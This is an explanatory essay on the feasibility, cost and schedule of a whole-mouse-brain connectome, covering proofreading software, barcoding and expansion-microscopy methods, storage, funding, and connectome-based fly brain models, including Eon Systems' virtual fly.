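Payne predicted in December 2024 that a team could finish the first map by the end of 2029, for at most a hundredth of the existing cost. E11 Bio would use expansion microscopy and its protein barcodes. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 expects the whole project to cost $100 million.

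Payne expects imaging to cost a tenth as much as with electron microscopes, and segmentation to cost between a hundredth and a tenth of Wellcome's figure. Imaging would then cost about $30 million and segmentation between $8 million and $80 million. In the best case, $62 million of the $100 million would remain for proofreading and everything else, so the cost of proofreading would have to fall by a factor of at least 110 to 340. In the worst case, imaging and segmentation alone would cost more than $100 million.

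Schons gives the same price and the same five years. This isn't much independent support, because E11's barcodes are one of his main reasons and he thanks Payne for help. Later in the essay he is more cautious. Assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each later one in the tens of millions.

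PATHFINDER, another of his reasons, would not by itself bring the total down to $100 million. Cutting Wellcome's proofreading costs by PATHFINDER's factor of 80 leaves $90–260 million, and cutting Schons's $1,000 per neuron by the same factor leaves nearly $900 million. A $100 million map would cost about $1.40 per neuron, including imaging. Recent zebrafish projects have cost about $100 per neuron.

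The estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Method | Time | First map | Each later map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott and colleagues (2020) | Electron microscopy | Years, not decades | Hundreds of millions of dollars | "Vastly less expensive" |
| NIH BRAIN Initiative workshops (2021) | Electron microscopy | 5–10 years for imaging alone | No price in the summary | No price in the summary |
| Wellcome (2023) | Electron microscopy, human proofreading | Up to 17 years; goal of 10–15 | About $8–22 billion | At least $7–21 billion if people still proofread |
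| Rodriques (2023) | Light microscopy, no proofreading | None given | None given | About $10 million |
| BRAIN CONNECTS (2023) | Mainly electron microscopy for the mouse | A thirtieth by 2028; infrastructure for the whole by 2033 | $150 million for the first grants, not for a whole map | None given |
| Payne (2024) | Expansion microscopy with barcodes | 5 years | About $100 million | $10 million to tens of millions |
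| Schons (2026) | Expansion microscopy, automated proofreading | About 5 years | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | Tens of millions of dollars |

Wellcome's cost for later maps is inferred from its proofreading figures. A laboratory can reuse its microscopes, but if people still do the proofreading, they have to be paid again for every mouse. Large savings on later maps therefore depend on automating the proofreading.

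For emulation, the cost of later maps may matter more than that of the first. Abbott and colleagues pointed out that every mouse connectome will be unique, since even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring. Researchers would need several maps to distinguish what is typical of mice from what is particular to one individual. Wellcome also thought that making the most of a whole-brain map would require many smaller maps, combined with recordings of activity or molecular labels.

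### What one cubic millimetre took

In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, gave the anatomy and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something scientists could never obtain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published both for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. The project began in 2016 as a $100 million US government effort, according to The New York Times (2025). The Allen Institute, Princeton University and Baylor College of Medicine led the work, which involved more than 100 scientists.

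The team first recorded the activity of about 76,000 cells in the visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into 28,000 slices, imaged each slice and used software to trace the cells. The resulting map covers about 200,000 cells, including some that are not neurons, and 523 million connections.

The images came to 1.6 petabytes. A whole mouse brain of about 450 cubic millimetres would produce roughly 720 petabytes at the same rate. That is between Wellcome's estimate of 500 petabytes and Abbott and colleagues' estimate of an exabyte, so both estimates still look reasonable.

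Scaling up the cost in the same way gives $45 billion, but this is a poor guide because the $100 million also paid for recording the living brain, inventing new methods and doing research meant to improve AI. The nine years between the start and the main publications are just as hard to scale up, because the team had already released data to other researchers in 2021.

The proofreading is unfinished. NIH was paying for more of it in April 2025, and Schons wrote in 2026 that it was continuing. Proofreading a typical cubic millimetre would take about 220 person-years at Wellcome's average, or about 3,100 at 40 hours a neuron. Software therefore identified most of the 523 million connections, and $100 million has not yet paid for a completely proofread map of one five-hundredth of a mouse brain.

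Mapping a small block also avoids much of the difficulty of mapping a whole brain. Many fibres leave the block, and the team can stop tracing them at its edge. In a whole brain, people or software have to trace each fibre to its end.

Scientists who spoke to The New York Times still thought mapping a whole mouse brain was possible. Davi Bock of the University of Vermont, who had not worked on MICrONS but had co-written *The Mind of a Mouse*, called it "totally doable". Forrest Collman, a MICrONS researcher at the Allen Institute, said his group had recently worked out how to cut extremely thin sections from an entire mouse brain. This removes one of the obstacles on the 2020 list. Gregory Jefferis of Cambridge University, who was also not involved in MICrONS, admired the work but said there was "still a mountain to climb".

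The New York Times reported that mapping a whole brain would take decades or centuries with the methods of the time, and that finishing within a decade would require new ones. Nobody quoted in the article gave a firm date. John Ngai, director of NIH's BRAIN Initiative, wrote only that the work would take "many years".

### Funding and progress up to late 2026

Funding for this work became less reliable soon after it began. Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's budget by 40% in 2024, and another 20% cut followed in March 2025. If the second cut applied to the already reduced budget, the total fell by more than half in two years.

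The Trump administration then cancelled two BRAIN CONNECTS grants as part of its wider cuts to Harvard. The grants had supported the work on the hippocampal formation and provided more than $4 million the previous year, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard and Princeton were already building new electron microscopes for the project. Ila Fiete of MIT, one of the investigators, described the project as a demonstration that the field could soon scale up to a whole mouse brain. Harvard offered to cover up to 80% of the lost funding until June 2026, but Sebastian Seung of Princeton warned that such help would be temporary.

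NIH seems to have restored at least some of the money. In June 2026, Find Trial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps* listed the Harvard centre as an active NIH-funded project. The listing is weak evidence of how much work the team can now afford. The interruption in funding may well have delayed the 2028 goal.

The Allen Institute has a separate BRAIN CONNECTS project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with electron microscopes. Its centre for whole-mouse mapping, led by Collman, received $5.6 million from NIH in 2024, and its project period runs to August 2028, according to AI Analytics' *BRAIN CONNECTS*. NIH is still looking for new methods. NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists a reissued call for proposals with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 and no fixed budget limit.

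Some funding comes from outside the United States. In 2024 Wellcome gave a grant to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, with Jefferis as one of the grantholders. The project aims to map complete vertebrate brains and eventually mammalian ones, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*.

The cheaper methods have made progress, but at scales far smaller than a whole mouse brain. Berkeley Lab (2025) announced in December that researchers had imaged two complete mouse olfactory bulbs, the parts of the brain that first process smell, at nanoscale resolution with a method called VIPS. They used the images to compare nerve fibres and their insulation in healthy and diseased mice, which is much easier than tracing every neuron. Another BRAIN CONNECTS project, listed by HigherGov, is testing whether expansion microscopy can work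 at the necessary resolution on blocks larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the state of the art according to the project's description. A whole mouse brain is around 450 times the size of a one-cubic-millimetre block.

E11 Bio planned to increase the volume it imaged about tenfold every year. Five tenfold increases would multiply the volume by 100,000, and the team would image most of the tissue in the final year. A one-year delay would therefore leave it with about a tenth of a brain at the end of 2029. Two of the five years have passed, and by late 2025 nobody had published a larger map of mouse wiring than MICrONS.

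Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) reported that he would build an imaging pipeline for many smaller projects, requested by researchers who lack the equipment, instead of taking on another "Mount Everest" connectome. This should make connectomics more widely available, but it means that one of the most experienced imaging groups will not be focusing on a whole mouse brain.

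The Harvard-led project may provide a better cost estimate. The team plans to track measures such as the output of a single microscope and use them to judge how feasible it is to map a whole mouse brain and what it would cost, according to the grant description on HigherGov. If the project keeps to its original schedule, those results should be available in 2028, a year before E11's deadline.

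## Whether new imaging and software can remove the human proofreaders

Some research groups are trying to reduce human proofreading by writing better software for tracing neurons, and others by making images in which neurons are easier to tell apart.

### How tracing goes wrong

Tracing software makes a lot of mistakes. The MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex covers about 200,000 cells. People made more than a million corrections to finish about 1,500 of its neurons, or roughly 700 per neuron, according to E11 Bio (2025).

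Splits and merges tend to affect different parts of a neuron. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the dendrites (the branches that receive signals) were generally complete but often had pieces of other cells attached. The axons, which can be much thinner, also had wrong pieces attached, and they stopped short. The team fully proofread the axons of 84 neurons and, for another 64, extended only the branches that mattered to the study.

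A split usually does less harm than a merge. The map loses the synapses on the missing piece, but the rest of the neuron is still right, and a proofreader can find the error by looking for the loose end. A merge adds false connections and is harder to spot, because the result looks like one continuous cell. Merges can also form chains, so if the software joins neuron A to B and B to C, it treats all three as a single cell.

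Merges are more dangerous in a large brain because longer fibres give each neuron more chances to be joined to a wrong one, even if the software makes no more errors per millimetre. In a small block, the edges cut fibres short and limit how far an error can spread. In a random network, once members have more than one link each on average, a large share of them starts to connect into one cluster. Each merge links two neurons, so the threshold is about one merge for every two neurons. A mouse neuron has about 2.6 centimetres of axon (1,800 kilometres shared among 70 million neurons), so this works out to one uncorrected merge every 5 centimetres. Real merges happen between neighbours, not at random, so the true threshold is probably somewhat different.

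Programmers therefore often prefer splits. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes software that first cuts neurons into too many pieces, so that almost no piece contains parts of two cells, and then joins the pieces. People have to fix any mistakes in the joining.

### Software that recognises the shape of a neuron

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, improves the joining stage. It generates many possible ways to assemble the pieces. A second neural network, which processes a larger area, then scores each result on how closely it resembles a real neuron. Schons explains that this network learned the usual branching patterns, curves and proportions from thousands of neurons that people had checked. A proposed neuron with two cell bodies, for example, should get a low score.

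The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. They estimated that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates had assumed.

Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 billion cubic micrometres, so it would take about 7.4 million hours at this speed. Schons doesn't specify whether these are hours of computer time or human time. Computer time would be a minor problem, since thousands of machines can work at once. But 67,200 is exactly 84 times 800, which suggests that a person could proofread 800 cubic micrometres an hour without PATHFINDER and 67,200 with it. If so, a whole mouse brain would still take about 3,700 person-years to proofread.

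| Estimate | Cubic micrometres per hour | Person-years for a mouse brain | Average time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome (2023) | 2,500 | 100,000 | 3 hours |
| Starting point implied by the 84-fold saving | 800 | 310,000 | 9 hours |
| With PATHFINDER | 67,200 | 3,700 | 6 minutes |

The 84-fold saving still leaves so much work because it starts from a figure three times as high as Wellcome's. Measured against Wellcome's estimate, the saving is only 27-fold. The higher figure, nine hours per neuron, may be more realistic because it is close to what the length of a mouse's wiring suggests.

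Doing 3,700 person-years of proofreading in five years would take about 740 people. They would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for outsourced proofreading, and $260–780 million at the wages implied by Wellcome's figures. With PATHFINDER, a $100 million mouse connectome is therefore possible only if proofreaders' wages are low and everything else costs very little.

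The 84-fold figure is also a best case because it comes from unusually good images, made by shaving the tissue with a beam of ions and photographing each new surface with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues want to see whether the figure holds for other datasets and types of microscope. Better images can reduce proofreading even without PATHFINDER. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a fivefold improvement for one type of neuron in a newer set of electron microscope images from the mouse hippocampus.

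Other groups have automated parts of the job. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that helped map the male fly's nervous system. It let proofreaders find 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the effort. The team also ran it on a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and it attached 200,000 of them without human checks. This saved about four person-years of work but raised the share of connections in the map by only 1.3 percentage points.

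Software has also become better at recognising merges. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested large language models and found them surprisingly good at fixing splits, but they struggled to identify merges. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, June 2026) reported that a specialised vision model trained on more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains matched human accuracy at both tasks.

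This is a big step, but recognising a merge is easier than repairing it, because the software still has to cut the object in the right place. Small error rates also add up. If each neuron needed 700 decisions, a model that was right 99.9% of the time would still leave a mistake in about half the neurons. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy can fall on tissue unlike the training data, but they can predict where this will happen, so proofreaders could focus on those areas.

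### Giving neurons different colours

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, gives the software more information. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, compare tracing neurons to reading a map of the London Underground, where the lines would be hard to tell apart at crossings if they were all the same colour.

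Researchers injected a mixture of viruses into the hippocampus of mice. Each virus carried the gene for one of 18 protein tags, and each infected neuron picked up a random selection of these genes. The neuron then made the corresponding tags, which spread through its branches so that every part of the cell carried the same barcode.

The team cut the mice's brains into slices, swelled the tissue to five times its width, and used antibodies to make the tags visible under a light microscope. A microscope can distinguish only a few colours at once, so the team stained a few tags, photographed them, washed off the antibodies and repeated the process with the next few. Twelve rounds of imaging captured all 18 tags and five proteins found at synapses.

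The software first uses the barcodes to separate neighbouring neurons, then rejoins broken pieces whose barcodes match. In the first step, tracing with the barcodes and other improvements required 690 corrections, compared with 1,466 for tracing in a single colour. Overall, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making an error.

The eightfold gain measures distance rather than human labour, and its baseline is single-colour light microscopy rather than the best electron microscope images, so it is hard to compare with PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain. The number of corrections matters more to proofreaders, and it only halved in the first step.

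The second step removed many of the remaining splits, but it created new merges. In a small test region, the score for split errors fell by 60%, from 0.144 to 0.057, while the score for merge errors nearly tripled, from 0.010 to 0.029. Park and colleagues can set the software to join fewer pieces, but this leaves more splits.

Barcodes have a clear advantage over software that relies on shape when part of a neuron is missing. In MICrONS, lost slices forced the team to reconstruct parts of the block separately. With barcodes, software can look for the same combination of tags on the other side of a gap. Park and colleagues simulated such gaps and found that this could work over distances of up to hundreds of micrometres.

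### How many barcodes a mouse brain needs

Each of the 18 tags is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. Even if the tags were spread evenly, about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each combination.

This is less of a problem than it sounds. To repair a break, the software looks for matching pieces within about 10 to 30 micrometres, so it doesn't matter if a neuron on the other side of the brain has the same barcode. What matters is the chance that one of the nearby candidates does:

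chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance that two neurons have the same barcode, and k is the number of wrong candidates nearby. If all combinations were equally common, p would be 1 in 262,144. But most neurons had only a few tags, so some combinations were much more common than others. Of the 146 cell bodies with a barcode, 120 had a unique one, and the other 26 shared theirs in groups of two to four. About 1 in 530 of all possible pairs of cells matched.

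| Wrong candidates nearby | False match if barcodes were evenly spread | False match at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 85% |

Each cubic millimetre of cortex contains 4 kilometres of axon, so about 1,250 axons pass within 10 micrometres of any point. Most of them are unbroken there, so the software doesn't have to consider them, and it can rule out others by their position. The brightness of each tag adds some information. Still, the present barcodes help identify a neuron but don't prove its identity, and they become less reliable across larger gaps, where there are more candidates.

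Each new tag doubles the number of combinations. Park and colleagues suggest using 30 tags, which would give about a billion combinations, and think this could give every cell in the mouse brain a unique barcode. Even if the combinations were equally common, about 6% of neurons would share a barcode with another neuron somewhere in the brain. That would do little harm, because two such neurons would rarely be close together.

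Missing barcodes are a bigger problem. Park and colleagues found tags in only 49% of the 298 cell bodies in their block. If the untagged cells were randomly distributed, about 24% of connections would have a barcode on both sides. Raising that to 95% would require barcodes in about 97.5% of neurons.

Reaching that many neurons throughout a brain would be difficult. The block was in an area that the team had injected directly. A virus injected into the bloodstream can reach the whole brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that even a promising new virus enters only 5–20% of cells. At 20%, just 4% of connections would have barcodes on both sides.

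Using more virus might not be enough to label every cell. The barcoded cells had about four tags each, or about two per cell counting the unlabelled ones. If every cell were equally easy to infect, only about 13% would have no tags. But 51% had none, so some cells were probably too far from the injection or resistant to the virus.

Mice engineered to make the tags themselves could avoid the need for a virus. Brainbow, a method published in 2007, did something similar with fluorescent proteins but gave only about 100 distinguishable colours. Software could also trace neurons that lack barcodes by their shape, as it does now, but the tissue would need a stain that makes every cell visible. The tracing would be easier if the software had already identified the barcoded fibres around those neurons.

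### Seeing every fibre with a light microscope

LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) provides this kind of stain. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) explains that light microscopes previously lacked the resolution and contrast to map all the connections in a piece of tissue. LICONN swells the tissue in several stages and stains nearly all the protein in it, so the cells' outlines stand out. It can distinguish details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep.

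The LICONN team traced the neurons with software developed for electron microscopy. The software starts at a point inside a neuron and fills outwards until it reaches the edge. People then proofread the result. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its accuracy was similar to that of the best electron microscope methods.

LICONN alone therefore doesn't remove the need for proofreaders. It makes the microscope much cheaper and shows which proteins are present, including those at gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. This could help modellers because gap junctions are hard to find with an electron microscope. Payne plans to combine PRISM with methods such as LICONN to give the software both barcodes and a detailed image of every cell.

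LICONN is still slow. It took about 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, and 74 would need five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes could image one in four years. They think LICONN could catch up, because its speed depends on the microscope rather than on how the tissue is prepared.

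Payne considers ExA-SPIM, a microscope developed at the Allen Institute, essential for this. It illuminates the tissue from the side with a thin sheet of light, so a camera can photograph a whole layer at once. The microscope can capture nearly a billion voxels a second, more than 50 times LICONN's rate, and has imaged entire mouse brains without slicing them.

But ExA-SPIM captures less detail in exchange for its wide field of view. It can distinguish features about a micrometre apart, or about 250 nanometres in the original brain if the tissue has swollen fourfold. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so neighbouring ones blur together. At this resolution, researchers can follow a few brightly labelled neurons across the brain but can't trace every neuron.

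Seeing details of 20 nanometres with the same lens would require the tissue to swell about 50-fold in each direction. Routine methods expand tissue 4 to 16 times, and the most advanced expand it 40 times or more. A mouse brain expanded 50-fold would fill more than 60 litres. Even at 20-fold it would fill 4 litres, so researchers would have to cut it up first or use a different lens. Park and colleagues expect that imaging a whole mouse brain for light-microscope connectomics would involve thousands of sections. Cutting so many sections increases the risk of losing tissue, which is one of the problems that barcodes are meant to solve.

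### From a speck of tissue to a whole brain

None of these methods has yet traced anything close to a whole mouse brain. The table uses the published test volumes and assumes a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres.

| Method | Volume tested | Increase needed for a whole mouse brain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATHFINDER | Under 1 mm³ of cortex | More than 500-fold | Human checking still needed |
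| PRISM | 0.01 mm³ of hippocampus | 50,000-fold | Barcodes in only half the neurons |
| LICONN | About 0.001 mm³ | 500,000-fold | Slow imaging, and people still proofread |
| ExA-SPIM | Whole mouse brain | None | Too coarse to trace all the wiring |

E11 Bio would need to reach about one cubic millimetre by the end of 2026 to keep to its plan of tenfold growth each year after the December 2024 pilot.

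In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) conclude that technologies for mapping whole brains are advancing rapidly but are not yet fully mature. They think mouse connectomes could soon become feasible.

Larger volumes could bring new kinds of error. Tissue may swell more in one direction than another, and different batches may swell by different amounts. Researchers would have to match the edges of thousands of pieces so accurately that software could follow a 50-nanometre fibre from one to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues consider distortion and differences between batches unsolved problems for very large volumes.

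Barcodes may also fade or change along a neuron. Park and colleagues found that the brightness of the tags in the cell body correlated strongly with their brightness at the far end of the traced neuron (R² = 0.82). However, their block was small. A cube of the same volume would be only about 0.2 millimetres wide, while some mouse axons run for centimetres.

Small samples can make the software look more reliable than it is. PATHFINDER and PRISM were each tested in a single brain region, but a whole brain includes dense bundles of nerve fibres and areas packed with tiny cells. Each region that people proofread adds to the variety of the training data, which should help. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the need for human work to keep falling, because each round of corrections improves the next version of the software.

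The software must also assign each synapse to the right neurons, because even perfect tracing would not produce an accurate connectome if many synapses were assigned to the wrong cells. PRISM scored 0.85 out of 1 on this task when Park and colleagues compared it with human annotators, so very roughly 15% of the assignments were wrong or missing. Their detailed analysis of synapses covered only six neurons, all of which people had proofread.

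### Keeping the images

Electron microscope images of a mouse brain would take up about 500,000 terabytes, so Payne's estimate of more than $1 billion to store them works out to about $2,000 per terabyte.

Barcodes could increase the amount of data. At LICONN's resolution, a single-colour image of a mouse brain would take about 200,000 terabytes, at one byte per voxel. Recording all 23 of PRISM's tags and synaptic proteins at the same resolution would take 23 times as much. But barcodes don't have to be as sharp as the outlines of the cells. Recording them at PRISM's coarser resolution would add only about 120,000 terabytes, and the total would still be smaller than for electron microscopy.

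Compression could reduce the cost much further. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that makes the images 128 times smaller without harming the reconstruction of neurons. If it worked equally well on a whole brain, the 500,000 terabytes would shrink to about 4,000, and the cost would fall from $1 billion to about $8 million. Payne proposes processing the images as they come off the microscopes, so nobody has to store the full set.

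However, researchers can't recover details they have thrown away. For early maps of whole brains, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough data to see structures inside the cells, because nobody knows which details an emulation will need. Better tracing software might also benefit from the original images. For example, a team that had deleted its images in 2024 could not have used PATHFINDER on them a year later.

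### What would count as solving proofreading

People will probably always check some of the results. Payne expects the software to get some unusual cases wrong even with barcodes. A connectome can still be cheap if this checking no longer determines the cost or the schedule.

To proofread a mouse brain for $10 million at $10 an hour, people could spend an average of 51 seconds on each neuron. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, they would need about six minutes per neuron, so proofreading would have to be about seven times faster.

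The result must also be accurate. One merge every 5 centimetres of axon would be too many, because large numbers of neurons might be wrongly joined together. A stricter target might be one merge per 100 neurons, or about one every 2.6 metres. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, researchers would need to check nearly 8 metres of axon and find no merges. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 4,000 metres of axon, so the sample is manageable, but they would have to repeat the test in many parts of the brain.

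People checking the results should not rely on the software's own tracing, or they may miss its mistakes. For barcodes, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend comparing the results with electron microscope maps of similar tissue, which would show whether the method misses particular kinds of neuron or synapse.

The most convincing result would be accurate maps of several blocks, each at least a cubic millimetre, from brain regions the software was not trained on, with less than a minute of human work per neuron. Researchers would then need to show that the software could follow axons over much longer distances. The 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus that the Harvard-led team plans to map would be a good first test.

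## What whole-fly models show about wiring and behaviour

Plans to emulate a brain from its connectome assume that the wiring, with a little extra information, determines most of what the brain does. The adult fruit fly is the best animal for testing this assumption, because researchers have finished maps of its brain and begun to run models built from them.

### The fly maps

FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, came out in October 2024 and covers about 139,000 neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*, more than 50 laboratories and a group of volunteers did an estimated 33 years of work correcting the software's tracing. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron, within Schons's range of 20 to 30.

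The FlyWire team also predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, which a modeller has to know. They compared the map with an earlier partial one and found the wiring highly consistent between animals, with developmental defects in only about 0.5% of neurons. A model built from one fly is therefore likely to apply to others.

FlyWire covers only the brain. The motor neurons that move a fly's legs and wings are in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, made from a single animal. The map contains about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research announced the map's publication in September 2026 and called it the largest of any brain to date.

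### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of FlyWire into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which works rather like a leaking bucket. Inputs raise the neuron's voltage, which otherwise drains back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and starts again. For neuron i, the equations are:

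dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage (−52 millivolts) and gᵢ is the input still acting on it. T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron, j, fires, gᵢ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by the weight of the connection between them:

wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

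The sign is positive if neuron j is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Neuron i fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then drops back to −52 and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

Shiu and colleagues took the synapse counts from the connectome. For the signs, they used software that predicts which neurotransmitter (chemical messenger) a neuron releases, and assumed that GABA and glutamate inhibit and all the others excite. They took the voltages and time constants from earlier work on flies, so the 0.275 was the only number they could adjust. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one motor neuron, MN9, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

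The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest section of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar. This reflex suits a brain-only map because the map includes both the taste neurons and the motor neurons. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

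Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. The model did less well on the five types that a fly needs to extend its proboscis. Silencing three of them cut MN9's firing by more than 20%, but silencing the other two had little or no effect.

The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. It predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress feeding, although they had seemed to attract flies to weakly salty food. It also predicted that, unlike the neurons that sense bitterness, they would not block the response to very sweet food. Both predictions proved correct when the team switched the neurons on with light in living flies.

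The second test was grooming. A fly cleans its antennae when touch-sensitive neurons in them become active, and the model identified the main neurons already known to control this. Two groups of the touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to one of these neurons, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Synapse counts alone would not have predicted such a large difference. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's input, but the team has not yet tested this in flies.

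### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. Most came from a single screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 of the types cause proboscis movement, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. More informatively, the model identified 10 of those 14 types, with only one false alarm. Excluding the screen, 84% of its remaining predictions were correct.

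These predictions are mostly about whether a neuron responds, or whether silencing it weakens a reflex. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The tests also involve a small part of the brain, since even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total.

So the 91% doesn't mean the model reproduces 91% of what a fly does. But when Andregg announced Eon Systems' virtual fly in March 2026, he credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed 95% for the same brain model, in an announcement reprinted by Human Progress. The 95% figure probably comes from the screen.

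The model's mistakes show what the wiring leaves out. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit unless another input is already active. The model therefore failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also got a type called Usnea wrong, apparently because Usnea uses neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

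The model's results depend heavily on which connections excite and which inhibit. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the whole brain. When the team treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the model's one adjustable number by 30% had less effect, lowering accuracy from 91% to between 85% and 88%.

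### Training the missing numbers on a task

Shiu's model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues kept the wiring fixed but used machine learning to find the properties that a connectome doesn't show.

The model covered 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. All neurons of one type shared the same resting voltage and response speed, and all connections between the same two types had the same strength per synapse. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

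The team then trained the network to work out how things were moving in video clips. They used no recordings of brain activity in the training, so they could test the network against published recordings. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did best with the results of 26 studies. Taken together, the ten versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming. They also identified the fly's best-known motion detectors, cell types T4 and T5.

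Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. A network with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers could still distinguish cells that respond to brightening from those that respond to dimming, but it was poor at predicting which direction of motion each neuron responds to most strongly. Trained networks with only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

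Even together, they didn't always give a single answer. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in some of the 50 versions (average error on the video task 5.297), preferred downward motion in others (5.316) and had no preference in the rest (5.357). The correct group had slightly lower error, but a modeller without recordings would have had little reason to be confident in it. Knowing the neuron's real preference is enough to choose the right group, and also shows how two of the neuron types that feed into it behave. This is encouraging for emulation, because a few well-chosen recordings might resolve much of what a wiring map leaves open.

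This method would be harder to use on a mouse. The fly's motion pathway has an obvious task and repeats nearly the same small circuit about 700 times across the eye, so few unknown numbers remain. Much of a mouse's cortex has no single known task to train a model on.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial networks whose activity they already knew. When 10% of the possible connections existed, a map of the connections predicted activity well, with a correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. Real brains are sparsely connected, so they are closer to the 10% case. When the map also included rough estimates of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was. A mouse map that recorded the size of each synapse, which predicts its strength, would therefore be much more useful than one that showed only which neurons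 connect.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems' video from March 2026 shows a virtual fly following a trail of taste towards some banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. Andregg wrote that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly" and called the result a real uploaded animal. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described it more cautiously, as a combination of existing models:

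| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Model by Shiu and colleagues, built from the FlyWire connectome |
| Vision | Model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on the fly's behaviour so far |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan |
| Walking | Slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Chosen by hand |

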